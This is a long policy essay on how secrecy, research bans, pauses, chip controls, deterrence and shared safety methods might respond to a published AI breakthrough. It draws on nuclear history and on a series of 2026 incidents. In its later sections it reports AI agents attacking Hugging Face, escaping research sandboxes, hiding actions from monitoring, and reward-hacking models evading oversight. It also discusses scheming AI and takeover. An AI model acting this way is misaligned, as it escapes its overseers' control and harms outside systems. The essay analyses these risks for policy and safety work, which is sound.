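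The critic then imagines how this could fail. There are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI for customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them about the future. Countries can't check one another's AIs because none will let a foreign AI inspect its training data and code. People end up deploying AIs that give them a little of what they want but use over 99% of the resources for the AIs' own aims.

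The critic found this story more convincing than expected but still thinks such an extreme outcome is unlikely, partly because power will probably be concentrated enough for the people in charge to cooperate. A published breakthrough weakens this reason, because many more companies and governments would have to agree. It also makes the critic's other prediction, rule by a small elite, somewhat less likely. The story relies on somewhat misaligned AIs. The critic also considers a version where alignment is solved and companies stop offering honest AI because it makes them look bad, but doesn't think this is very likely either.

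In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as passive, describing how each loss of influence leads to the next but saying little about the resistance it would provoke. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled, which could help them organise. Jedlička also expects events to differ between countries, because workers have stronger protections in the European Union than in the United States, and the Chinese state tightly controls its companies.

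This history is the best evidence that people can compete in business without losing control of society. Over two centuries of fierce industrial competition, workers in many countries gained votes, unions and shorter hours. But employers needed workers, so a strike could cost them a lot of money. The screenwriters had power because studios couldn't make programmes without them. People would have to win similar protections before AI could replace them. Even Jedlička thinks the resistance could lead to serious conflict between those who profit from AI and those who lose by it.

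### What has happened so far

AI has taken over work fastest inside the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. Help Net Security reported in September that people at OpenAI had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

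Other businesses are moving more slowly. In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If rivals' use of AI were already forcing most firms to follow or shrink, more of them would probably report an effect on profit.

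Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code must be holding releases back. Human review may be part of it. If so, companies will be tempted to cut it, as in the example of the machine-parts firm.

The clearest sign of replacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, and the gap alone can't show how much of it is due to AI. But if companies stop training beginners, they may later have few experienced people to check an AI's work or take over from it.

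None of these figures measures power directly. A company can automate most of its tasks while people still make the important decisions, or keep most of its staff while managers approve whatever the AI recommends. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, which would test their argument more directly than employment or profits.

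## What could be prepared before a breakthrough is public?

Nobody can take back a published method, so some precautions work only if they are ready before it comes out. The inventors could keep the method secret, guard it against theft and use the time to test it. Governments could restrict the research that produces such methods, and safety researchers could prepare for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

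### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron, a particle from an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power industry or make a very powerful bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to work out how a few physicists tried to keep the next results from Nazi Germany.

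Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had feared a nuclear chain reaction for years. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. He predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind then.

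After the news about uranium, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he asked that nothing be published if uranium turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, the letter was more tentative. Szilard wrote that steps against publication might be necessary and promised to send a telegram if anyone agreed on them. No telegram came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they published the finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

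Enrico Fermi, working with Szilard at Columbia University, had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back its papers. At the end of March, Szilard and a friend sent a more careful plan to Paris. Everyone would still send papers to journals, to prove who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and a group in Washington promised to cooperate, so only the French still had to agree.

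Joliot's team refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in open science, and the team doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If someone else published first, they might lose funding for their work on nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, above the true figure of about 2.5. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, which began to support research.

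Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly and gave up on it as a reactor material. They relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

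That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. After protests from other scientists, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists first. The committee held back the sensitive ones and promised their authors credit later. Within weeks it controlled everything American researchers published on fission, without government help.

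### The silence was a clue

The missing papers also hinted at the secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then an army officer, looked through foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

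Flerov's letter was only one of several causes of the Soviet programme. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, says that Soviet spies reported the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, says that both scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small programme. Flerov could infer from the silence that the subject mattered, but not that carbon worked or how to make plutonium.

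An AI breakthrough would probably be harder to keep secret. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were running this kind of experiment, which needed a strong radioactive source and unusual skill. Far more groups can run small AI experiments. If each group that finds a method independently has a 90% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all of them do is 81% for two groups but only 12% for twenty. Breit could also reach nearly every author through a few journals, whereas AI researchers post papers publicly on arXiv and code on GitHub without waiting for a journal editor.

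The inventors also have to realise what they have found. The Berkeley physicists didn't, and a university group might not either if its method shows its full strength only on a big computing cluster. Some inventors would have a lot to lose by keeping quiet. Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had made a name for themselves, and a doctoral student with an AI breakthrough would need something similar.

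Still, hiding the later fission results helped even after the first ones were public, because building a bomb took many discoveries. Hiding later results could also help if an AI method needs years of further improvement, as Greenblatt expects. It would help much less if the first paper already contained nearly everything, which is closer to what Byrnes fears.

### What AI laboratories hold back

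AI laboratories now restrict publication mainly to protect their business. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One DeepMind researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. All these accounts rely on the Financial Times report. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

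A six-month embargo like DeepMind's can protect a commercial lead, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous method out of circulation for long. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own about four months later, although OpenAI had kept most of its method secret. The embargo also doesn't stop DeepMind from using what it holds back. DeepMind itself decides what would hurt its business, whereas in 1940 a committee of outside physicists judged whether a result was dangerous.

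By 2026 the leading American companies were also working harder to hide their models' reasoning, because rivals were trying to extract it and train on it. But DeepSeek kept publishing, with a paper on R1 in 2025 and a report on V4 in April 2026. Its rivals therefore face a problem like Fermi's at Columbia in 1939, when he saw little point in staying silent once the French had published.

### The case for openness

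Szilard later argued strongly for the advantages of open publication, as did Edward Teller, who had supported him in 1939. Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness as several separate choices, because a developer can be open about code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, and he thinks openness about safety techniques and goals also looks good in the long term.

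Bostrom worries more about openness in code and science, and possibly in capabilities, around the time advanced AI arrives. Such openness could make the race so close that no developer can win while using a safety method that causes delay or weakens its AI. Publishing a breakthrough is a form of openness about science, and it comes at the time when Bostrom thinks that openness could do the most harm.

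One reason to publish is that outsiders can't check a method they don't know. The DeepMind reports show how secrecy can prevent such checks. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company held back work showing its own models did worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Customers and safety researchers would want to know about both.

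In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks the world would be in trouble whether or not the inventors kept the new AI secret. If people learned how it worked, takeoff would be so fast that they would have no time to do anything useful with the knowledge. If the inventors kept it secret, there could be no public assessment of the risks or widespread alignment research, and society could do little to prepare its defences.

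Secrecy can also concentrate power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone did. Publishing the method would give others a chance to build their own, although the owners of the biggest computing clusters would still have an advantage.

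Another fear is that secrecy makes rivals speed up, because they imagine the worst about what they can't see. Flerov's letter is a good example, but the kind of clue he found may be rarer today. Physicists had previously published almost everything, so he noticed when papers were missing. When a company routinely holds back its best work, one more missing paper doesn't stand out. A rumour like the one that set OpenAI to work on the Millennium Prize Problems seems more likely to give a secret away than a missing paper.

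Bostrom's distinction suggests a compromise that is hard to carry out, in which developers publish safety techniques but keep secret how to make the AI more capable. Byrnes complains that researchers looking for a more powerful kind of AI already describe their work with words like "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability", and sincerely believe that it helps safety. Also, nobody can test a safety technique for a new kind of AI without knowing something about how that AI works. The inventors could share the details with a small trusted group, as Szilard proposed. But Niels Bohr, who went along with Szilard's plan, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

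### Guarding the secret and using the time

A laboratory that keeps its method secret also has to protect it from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by the Technical Governance Team at the research institute MIRI, lists about 400 questions that need better answers, including how developers can secure their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets.

Protecting a method is probably harder than protecting weights. Weights are large files, so a company can limit how much data leaves the building and notice an unusual transfer. But an engineer could memorise something as short as the 30-page guide Greenblatt described and leave with it. Protecting a method therefore depends on how many people know it, whether they stay with the company and whether rivals can bribe or threaten them.

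Very good security can make other countries nervous. If a laboratory hid its progress completely, a rival government might not know whether it still had time to negotiate. The MIRI team describes a possible world in which governments hold back from racing because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Those projects would need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor them.

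If the secret holds, the inventors can spend their lead on careful testing. Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best and doesn't expect developers to do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

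The inventors also don't know exactly how long they have. A group that thinks it is six months ahead might plan four months of tests. If it is really three months ahead, a rival will catch up a month before the tests are finished. Byrnes also expects the new AI to keep learning after training, which would make testing difficult. The AI might fail to understand something dangerous during a test and work it out by itself a few weeks later.

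### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues, from the same MIRI team, want governments to prevent the discovery. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people could build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4, and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with hardware more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

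A sufficiently efficient method would make these limits useless. If it were a thousand times as efficient, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP run with 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level where supervision starts. Under the treaty's assumptions about chip speed, 16 unmonitored H100s could do that in about 17 hours. Ordinary progress would have the same effect more slowly. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, one H100 could do the work of 16 within three years. If it fell 20-fold each year, which is Scher's guess in his separate study of algorithmic progress, that would take less than a year.

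The treaty would therefore also restrict research on training methods that bring general AI much closer to superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute it needs, on ways of spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't advance general AI.

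Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them where the limits were and punished violations. It would also provide a secure way to report dangerous discoveries made by accident, which the university group in this scenario would need. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had previously done restricted research and keep track of where they worked. They could also place auditors in organisations with similar projects. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

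People who reported secret work would get legal protection and an offer of asylum. If there were credible evidence of a violation, a country would have to open the site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But a council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. On this wording, either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

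The number of people the agencies would have to watch depends on the kind of breakthrough. Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced AI, and that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could keep track of that many. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and several million to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. An improvement to giant language models would probably come from the first two groups, but a cheap new method could come from any of the four.

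The draft borrows from nuclear history. Under a 1946 American law, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. A centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. The second example may be more useful, because a treaty would put many AI researchers out of work.

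Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but they think an unrestricted race would carry a greater risk of tyranny. In their July 2026 version, they also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes starting with smaller steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and adding verified limits on training later. MIRI adds that a crisis or near miss could change what governments are willing to do, but in this scenario the crisis might be the publication itself.

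### Research too small to see

Byrnes's main objection in *Foom & Doom 1* is that the dangerous research looks harmless. He finds it hard to imagine any government restricting a paper about a toy model the way governments restrict nuclear weapon secrets. He thinks they are so unlikely to regulate people who post toy models on arXiv and GitHub that discussing it is a waste of time.

Both sides of this argument can cite American restrictions on software. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States used arms export rules until 1996 to limit the private development and use of encryption. Byrnes recalls that export restrictions on an algorithm, probably under the same rules, failed to stop it from spreading, and that the courts found them unconstitutional. The law can slow the spread of an algorithm for a while, but these restrictions are a poor precedent for keeping one secret when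 anyone can copy it.

Scher and colleagues partly agree with Byrnes. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different kind of AI without being noticed. Their treaty could restrict brain-inspired AI too, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But if Byrnes is right, that won't seem likely until shortly before superintelligence is developed. He also warns that campaigns against large language models help researchers who want to replace them, because those researchers can say they dislike language models too.

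Even an imperfect ban on research could delay a discovery. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so cutting off funding and publication would discourage many of them. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of finding the method each year, and a ban stops 90% of the work. If the yearly chance falls in proportion, to 1%, the chance of a discovery within ten years falls from about 65% to about 10%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the most determined researchers would be the least likely to stop. Some of them would work in secret, so a breakthrough that would otherwise have been public might be hidden.

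### Safety research for an unknown design

Byrnes puts more hope in starting safety research early. He wants alignment methods and procedures for testing an AI in isolation to be ready before the new kind of AI seems relevant. On his short timetable, researchers who waited for its first impressive results would have to solve the hard problems during a race.

They might hope that the new AI would do the safety research for them. Byrnes expects this help to come too late, because an AI able to contribute to alignment research could invent superintelligence much more easily. The AI might also produce safety ideas that impressed people but didn't work. Today's language models could help earlier, but he thinks they will remain useful tools and never become independent researchers. Other people expect much more from language models, and if they are right, there may be more time to prepare than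 he thinks.

One objection is that nobody can prepare well for a design they haven't seen. Byrnes answers that researchers can already study the brain, which he expects the new AI to resemble. If he is wrong, much of his work might not apply. Greenblatt thinks powerful AI probably won't be brain-like, even if it turns out very different from language models.

Early work could also bring the danger sooner. Researchers can't find out how a brain-like AI would form its goals without understanding how the brain learns, and that knowledge could help someone build such an AI. Byrnes says that inventing the new kind of AI is part of the problem. Researchers in his field therefore have to decide which of their results to publish, and they have no committee like Breit's to consult.

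Governments and companies can make some preparations without knowing how the new algorithm will work. Byrnes suggests that governments announce in advance that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI work, before they decide whether to use it. The paper also asks what a good emergency plan for companies and governments would look like. Officials could settle who has the authority to order a pause, and practise ordering one.

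## What could still be done after publication?

Once the method is public, nobody can stop people from learning it. Governments and companies can still limit who has the chips to use it, persuade developers to slow down, and protect the systems that a dangerous AI might attack. These measures take time, so their success depends largely on how soon many people could build something dangerous.

### The adaptation buffer

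In her AI policy newsletter, *Rising Tide*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argued in April 2025 that using this time well is a more realistic answer to misuse than trying to stop AI from spreading.

Suppose a capability costs C to reach when it first appears, counts as widely available at a cost of W, and gets cheaper by a factor of g each year. The buffer in years is then

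log(C/W) / log(g)

In the earlier example, the cards needed to train a dangerous AI cost $2 billion. If such an AI counts as widely available once the cards cost $2 million, and the cost falls tenfold each year, the buffer is three years. A published method that immediately cut the cost a hundredfold would shorten the buffer to one year. A thousandfold cut would leave only the time that smaller developers need to get the method working. The real buffer can be even shorter, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months.

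The breakthrough would also lead to abilities that no AI has yet. Suppose the biggest company reaches one of them two months after publication, and groups with 1,000 cards reach it after six months. The buffer is then four months, but if the company keeps quiet about its result for the first three, everyone else has only one month to prepare.

### How long responses take

The events of 2026 give some idea of how fast companies and governments can act. The table shows how far each response had got by early December.

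| Response | Starting point | Result by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Attack on Hugging Face in July | Over by mid-August, except for the largest run, which restarted on 28 August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Incident on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October | 11 days |
| White House accord | Staff letter of 28 July | Trump and six companies signed on 29 September | 9 weeks |
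| Carrying out the accord | Signing on 29 September | Auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | 13 to 18 weeks, if the companies meet the dates |
| US–China dialogue | Announcement on 25 September | Trump and Xi discussed military AI on 19 November | 8 weeks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Governor's signature in December 2025 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | About a year |
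| Illinois's audit law | Governor's signature in July 2026 | Audits due from 2028 | At least 17 months |

Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the staff letter, which called for more coordination on the pace of AI development. The accord came nine weeks later, though the letter may have had little to do with it. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

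Officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The minimum standards and a review by each company's board should follow by the end of January. That deadline is six months after the letter, even though no legislature had to vote.

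The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement included a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But just before the leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* described the channel as something the talks still aimed to establish.

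At that meeting, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This could make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't slow down a developer using a published method.

Laws take longer, even after legislators have agreed on the text. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. Official scientific advice is slow too. The *International AI Safety Report*, which 30 countries support, added shorter updates because one report a year couldn't keep up with the technology, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains.

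A four-month buffer would give a company time to pause, or a few companies time to sign an accord, but it would be far too short to pass a new law like those in New York and Illinois. The quickest responses are the ones people have agreed on in advance. For example, OpenAI introduced a rule in August for when its monitoring system detects that an AI has probably broken a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

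### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The pauses of 2026 are the main evidence that developers in a race can slow down. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face a week earlier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped all research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before resuming it.

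OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run while it tested safeguards in smaller ones. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The largest run restarted on 28 August. When OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

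On 7 August OpenAI had also announced that it would delay its new model Astra because of the model's hacking ability. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, even though OpenAI had spent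 much of the summer strengthening its defences. A short pause can therefore be useful if developers use it to look for faults.

Outsiders have a harder time confirming that a company has fixed those faults. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its released products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

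Anthropic began some of its work before the July incidents, without a public disaster forcing it to. For about a month from April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and software in which its models practise. It had been producing them faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10%. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

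After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and for several weeks it paused training in its riskier environments. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

In February, however, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause training if its models became too capable to control. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). So Anthropic was willing to stop some work for a few weeks to fix particular faults, but not to promise a long pause while close rivals kept going. Few developers would have a significant lead after a breakthrough became public, so a promise with that condition would rarely apply.

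Only two companies were involved in these pauses, and only six signed the accord. Companies like these can absorb a delay of a few weeks and have staff who know what to look for. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the AI activity it checks. A developer with 1,000 cards who copied this system would need about 167 of them to monitor the other 833, and someone on call overnight to respond to alarms. Many of the hundreds of developers using a published method would probably skip this monitoring.

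### Controls on chips and data centres

Governments can't count on every developer to pause, so they would also need tools that work on developers who refuse. The table gives a rough judgement of five tools for the three cases in the earlier example, where training the dangerous AI takes a million-card data centre, a thousand cards or a single card.

| Tool | Data centre | Thousand cards | One card |
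|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips and data centres | Probably works | Slows many developers | Hardly works |
| Threatened sabotage | Might work between states | Very unlikely to work | Doesn't work |
| Agreed halt | Possible for a few companies and governments | Would miss many developers | Depends on volunteers |
| Shared safety methods | Work if developers use them | Work for willing developers | Work for willing developers if they need little compute |
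| Protection of vital systems | Helps | Helps | Helps, but against many more possible attackers |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes treating AI chips like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, from the newsletter thezvi, describes the technical measures the paper discusses. Chips could report where they are, stop working outside a permitted area, or prove to an inspector what software they are running. Limits on networking could stop people from joining many chips into one large machine.

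The more electricity a developer uses, the more easily inspectors can find it. A powerful gaming card draws about 400 watts, so a million cards need 400 megawatts before cooling. A site that large needs its own connection to the power grid and is very hard to hide. A thousand cards would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much electricity as 300 American homes, while a single card uses less than a toaster.

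New controls on chip sales also don't affect chips people already own, so Chinese companies would keep theirs even if the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, as Bessent said in November it would. Controls on renting chips could work faster, since a cloud company can cut off a suspicious customer the same day.

If such checks kept every unsupervised developer below 100 cards, and the published method needed 1,000 cards for a month, training would take those developers ten months. Everyone else would have nine extra months to prepare, though improvements to the method would soon shorten that delay. If the method needed only one card, the limit would make no difference. Byrnes expects something close to this, and writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that knowing the location of every giant data centre and the code it runs would help governments only marginally.

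### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the threat of nuclear retaliation. If a state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would try to stop it, first with sabotage or cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with missile strikes on its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to reach superintelligence first. To keep any conflict limited, states could agree on which projects were unacceptable, build data centres far from cities and use AI to help with inspections.

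thezvi doubts that states would believe the threat. Each would have to be confident that a rival took superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and superintelligence is harder to recognise than a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect well-funded sabotage to delay a project by months, but thezvi isn't sure even of that.

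The proposal also depends on training becoming so expensive that it can only happen in large, obvious facilities. If 1,000 cards were enough, an attack on one site would leave all the others running, many of them in the attacker's own country or in friendly ones. A threat against data centres might also lead governments to spread their projects over small hidden sites that nobody could inspect.

### An agreed halt

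If states can't force one another to stop, they might still agree to stop. Anthropic thinks that slowing down the whole industry, unlike slowing down one company, requires companies and governments to coordinate. It wants a lawful, verifiable way to do this as soon as possible. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

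Bessent answered that week, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The dialogue with China would have to solve that problem. Companies' lobbying is another obstacle. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

If the method needed a data centre, a few companies and the American and Chinese governments could stop most of the work, within days if they had agreed on terms and inspections before publication. If it needed only 1,000 cards, many more countries would have to pass laws and enforce them against thousands of organisations. If only the big companies halted, someone who ignored the halt could then build the first powerful system. This risk would be easier to accept if the companies used their idle chips to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

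### Sharing safety methods

A developer who has decided to use the breakthrough might still agree to use it more safely. The number of developers matters less here, because a safety method is as easy to copy as the breakthrough.

Rival companies already shared some safety knowledge in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tested its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow common rules. For example, testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because models often look for a way around an impossible one.

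Anthropic also tested the effects of careless training by deliberately training a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to that degree. If this result holds for other developers, a small group could make its AI safer by avoiding training tasks that allow cheating, without buying more chips.

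The experiment used a language model, though, and a breakthrough might lead to a very different kind of AI. Byrnes expects the new kind to be much harder to align and much more likely to scheme and deceive, so there might be no good safety method to share in the first months. Sharing also can't help when an owner wants to do harm, and a developer in a hurry might skip any precaution that takes time.

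### Protecting vital systems

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control also gets in the way of good uses. They recommend adding societal adaptation to these controls, which means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to some extent. Society can try to avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy their effects. For example, if criminals might use AI to attack hospitals, police can pursue the gangs, hospitals can fix flaws in their software, and good backups can let doctors keep treating patients after an attack.

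These measures don't require anyone to find the developer, so they help even if the method runs on one card. But they can take a long time to reach everyone who needs them. Brotli, for example, is a data compression tool used in popular web software. Its programmers fixed a fault in its source code in February 2026, before anyone knew attackers could exploit it, but didn't release a new version at the time. OpenAI found the danger more than six months later, during its second pause. Brotli's programmers have since released updated versions, but operators of affected websites still have to install them.

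A developer can help defenders by giving them a new capability first. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then to more people working on defence, while other users got a more restricted model. Nobody could release a published method in stages like this. But the first companies to build strong systems with it could still use whatever buffer was left to give hospitals, power companies and software maintainers access before selling the systems to everyone.

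### Would there be any time at all?

Byrnes gives the strongest reason to think that all these responses would come too late. He guesses that at most 30 person-years of research would still be needed after the first impressive results. That is 11 days of work for 1,000 people, the same length as OpenAI's second pause. Research never divides that neatly, but a famous paper would attract thousands of people, and the amount of research still needed could be close to zero. If he is also right that the new AI would have hardly any users before that research was finished, there would be few ordinary accidents to alert the public.

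Byrnes also thinks a hostile AI could kill everyone after very little preparation, even if people were still running the power stations and chip factories. He expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, so the AI could rebuild what it needed on its own.

The best reply is that people can't turn a method into a powerful working system as quickly as he thinks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates inventing a capability from the later stages of building products and adapting to them, and he sees a big gap between models and useful products. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra asks him whether AI might instead transfer skills from areas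 where data is easy to collect.

Byrnes would go further than Cotra. He writes that all people have roughly the same brain design, yet someone who tries a new remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within hours. One AI design could likewise learn any job without further research. This is a strong argument that engineers wouldn't have to adapt the AI to each job, but the AI might still need time to learn. Even a talented graduate takes months to understand how a company works. An AI might learn faster, especially if its copies could share what they learned, but it would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for people to make decisions.

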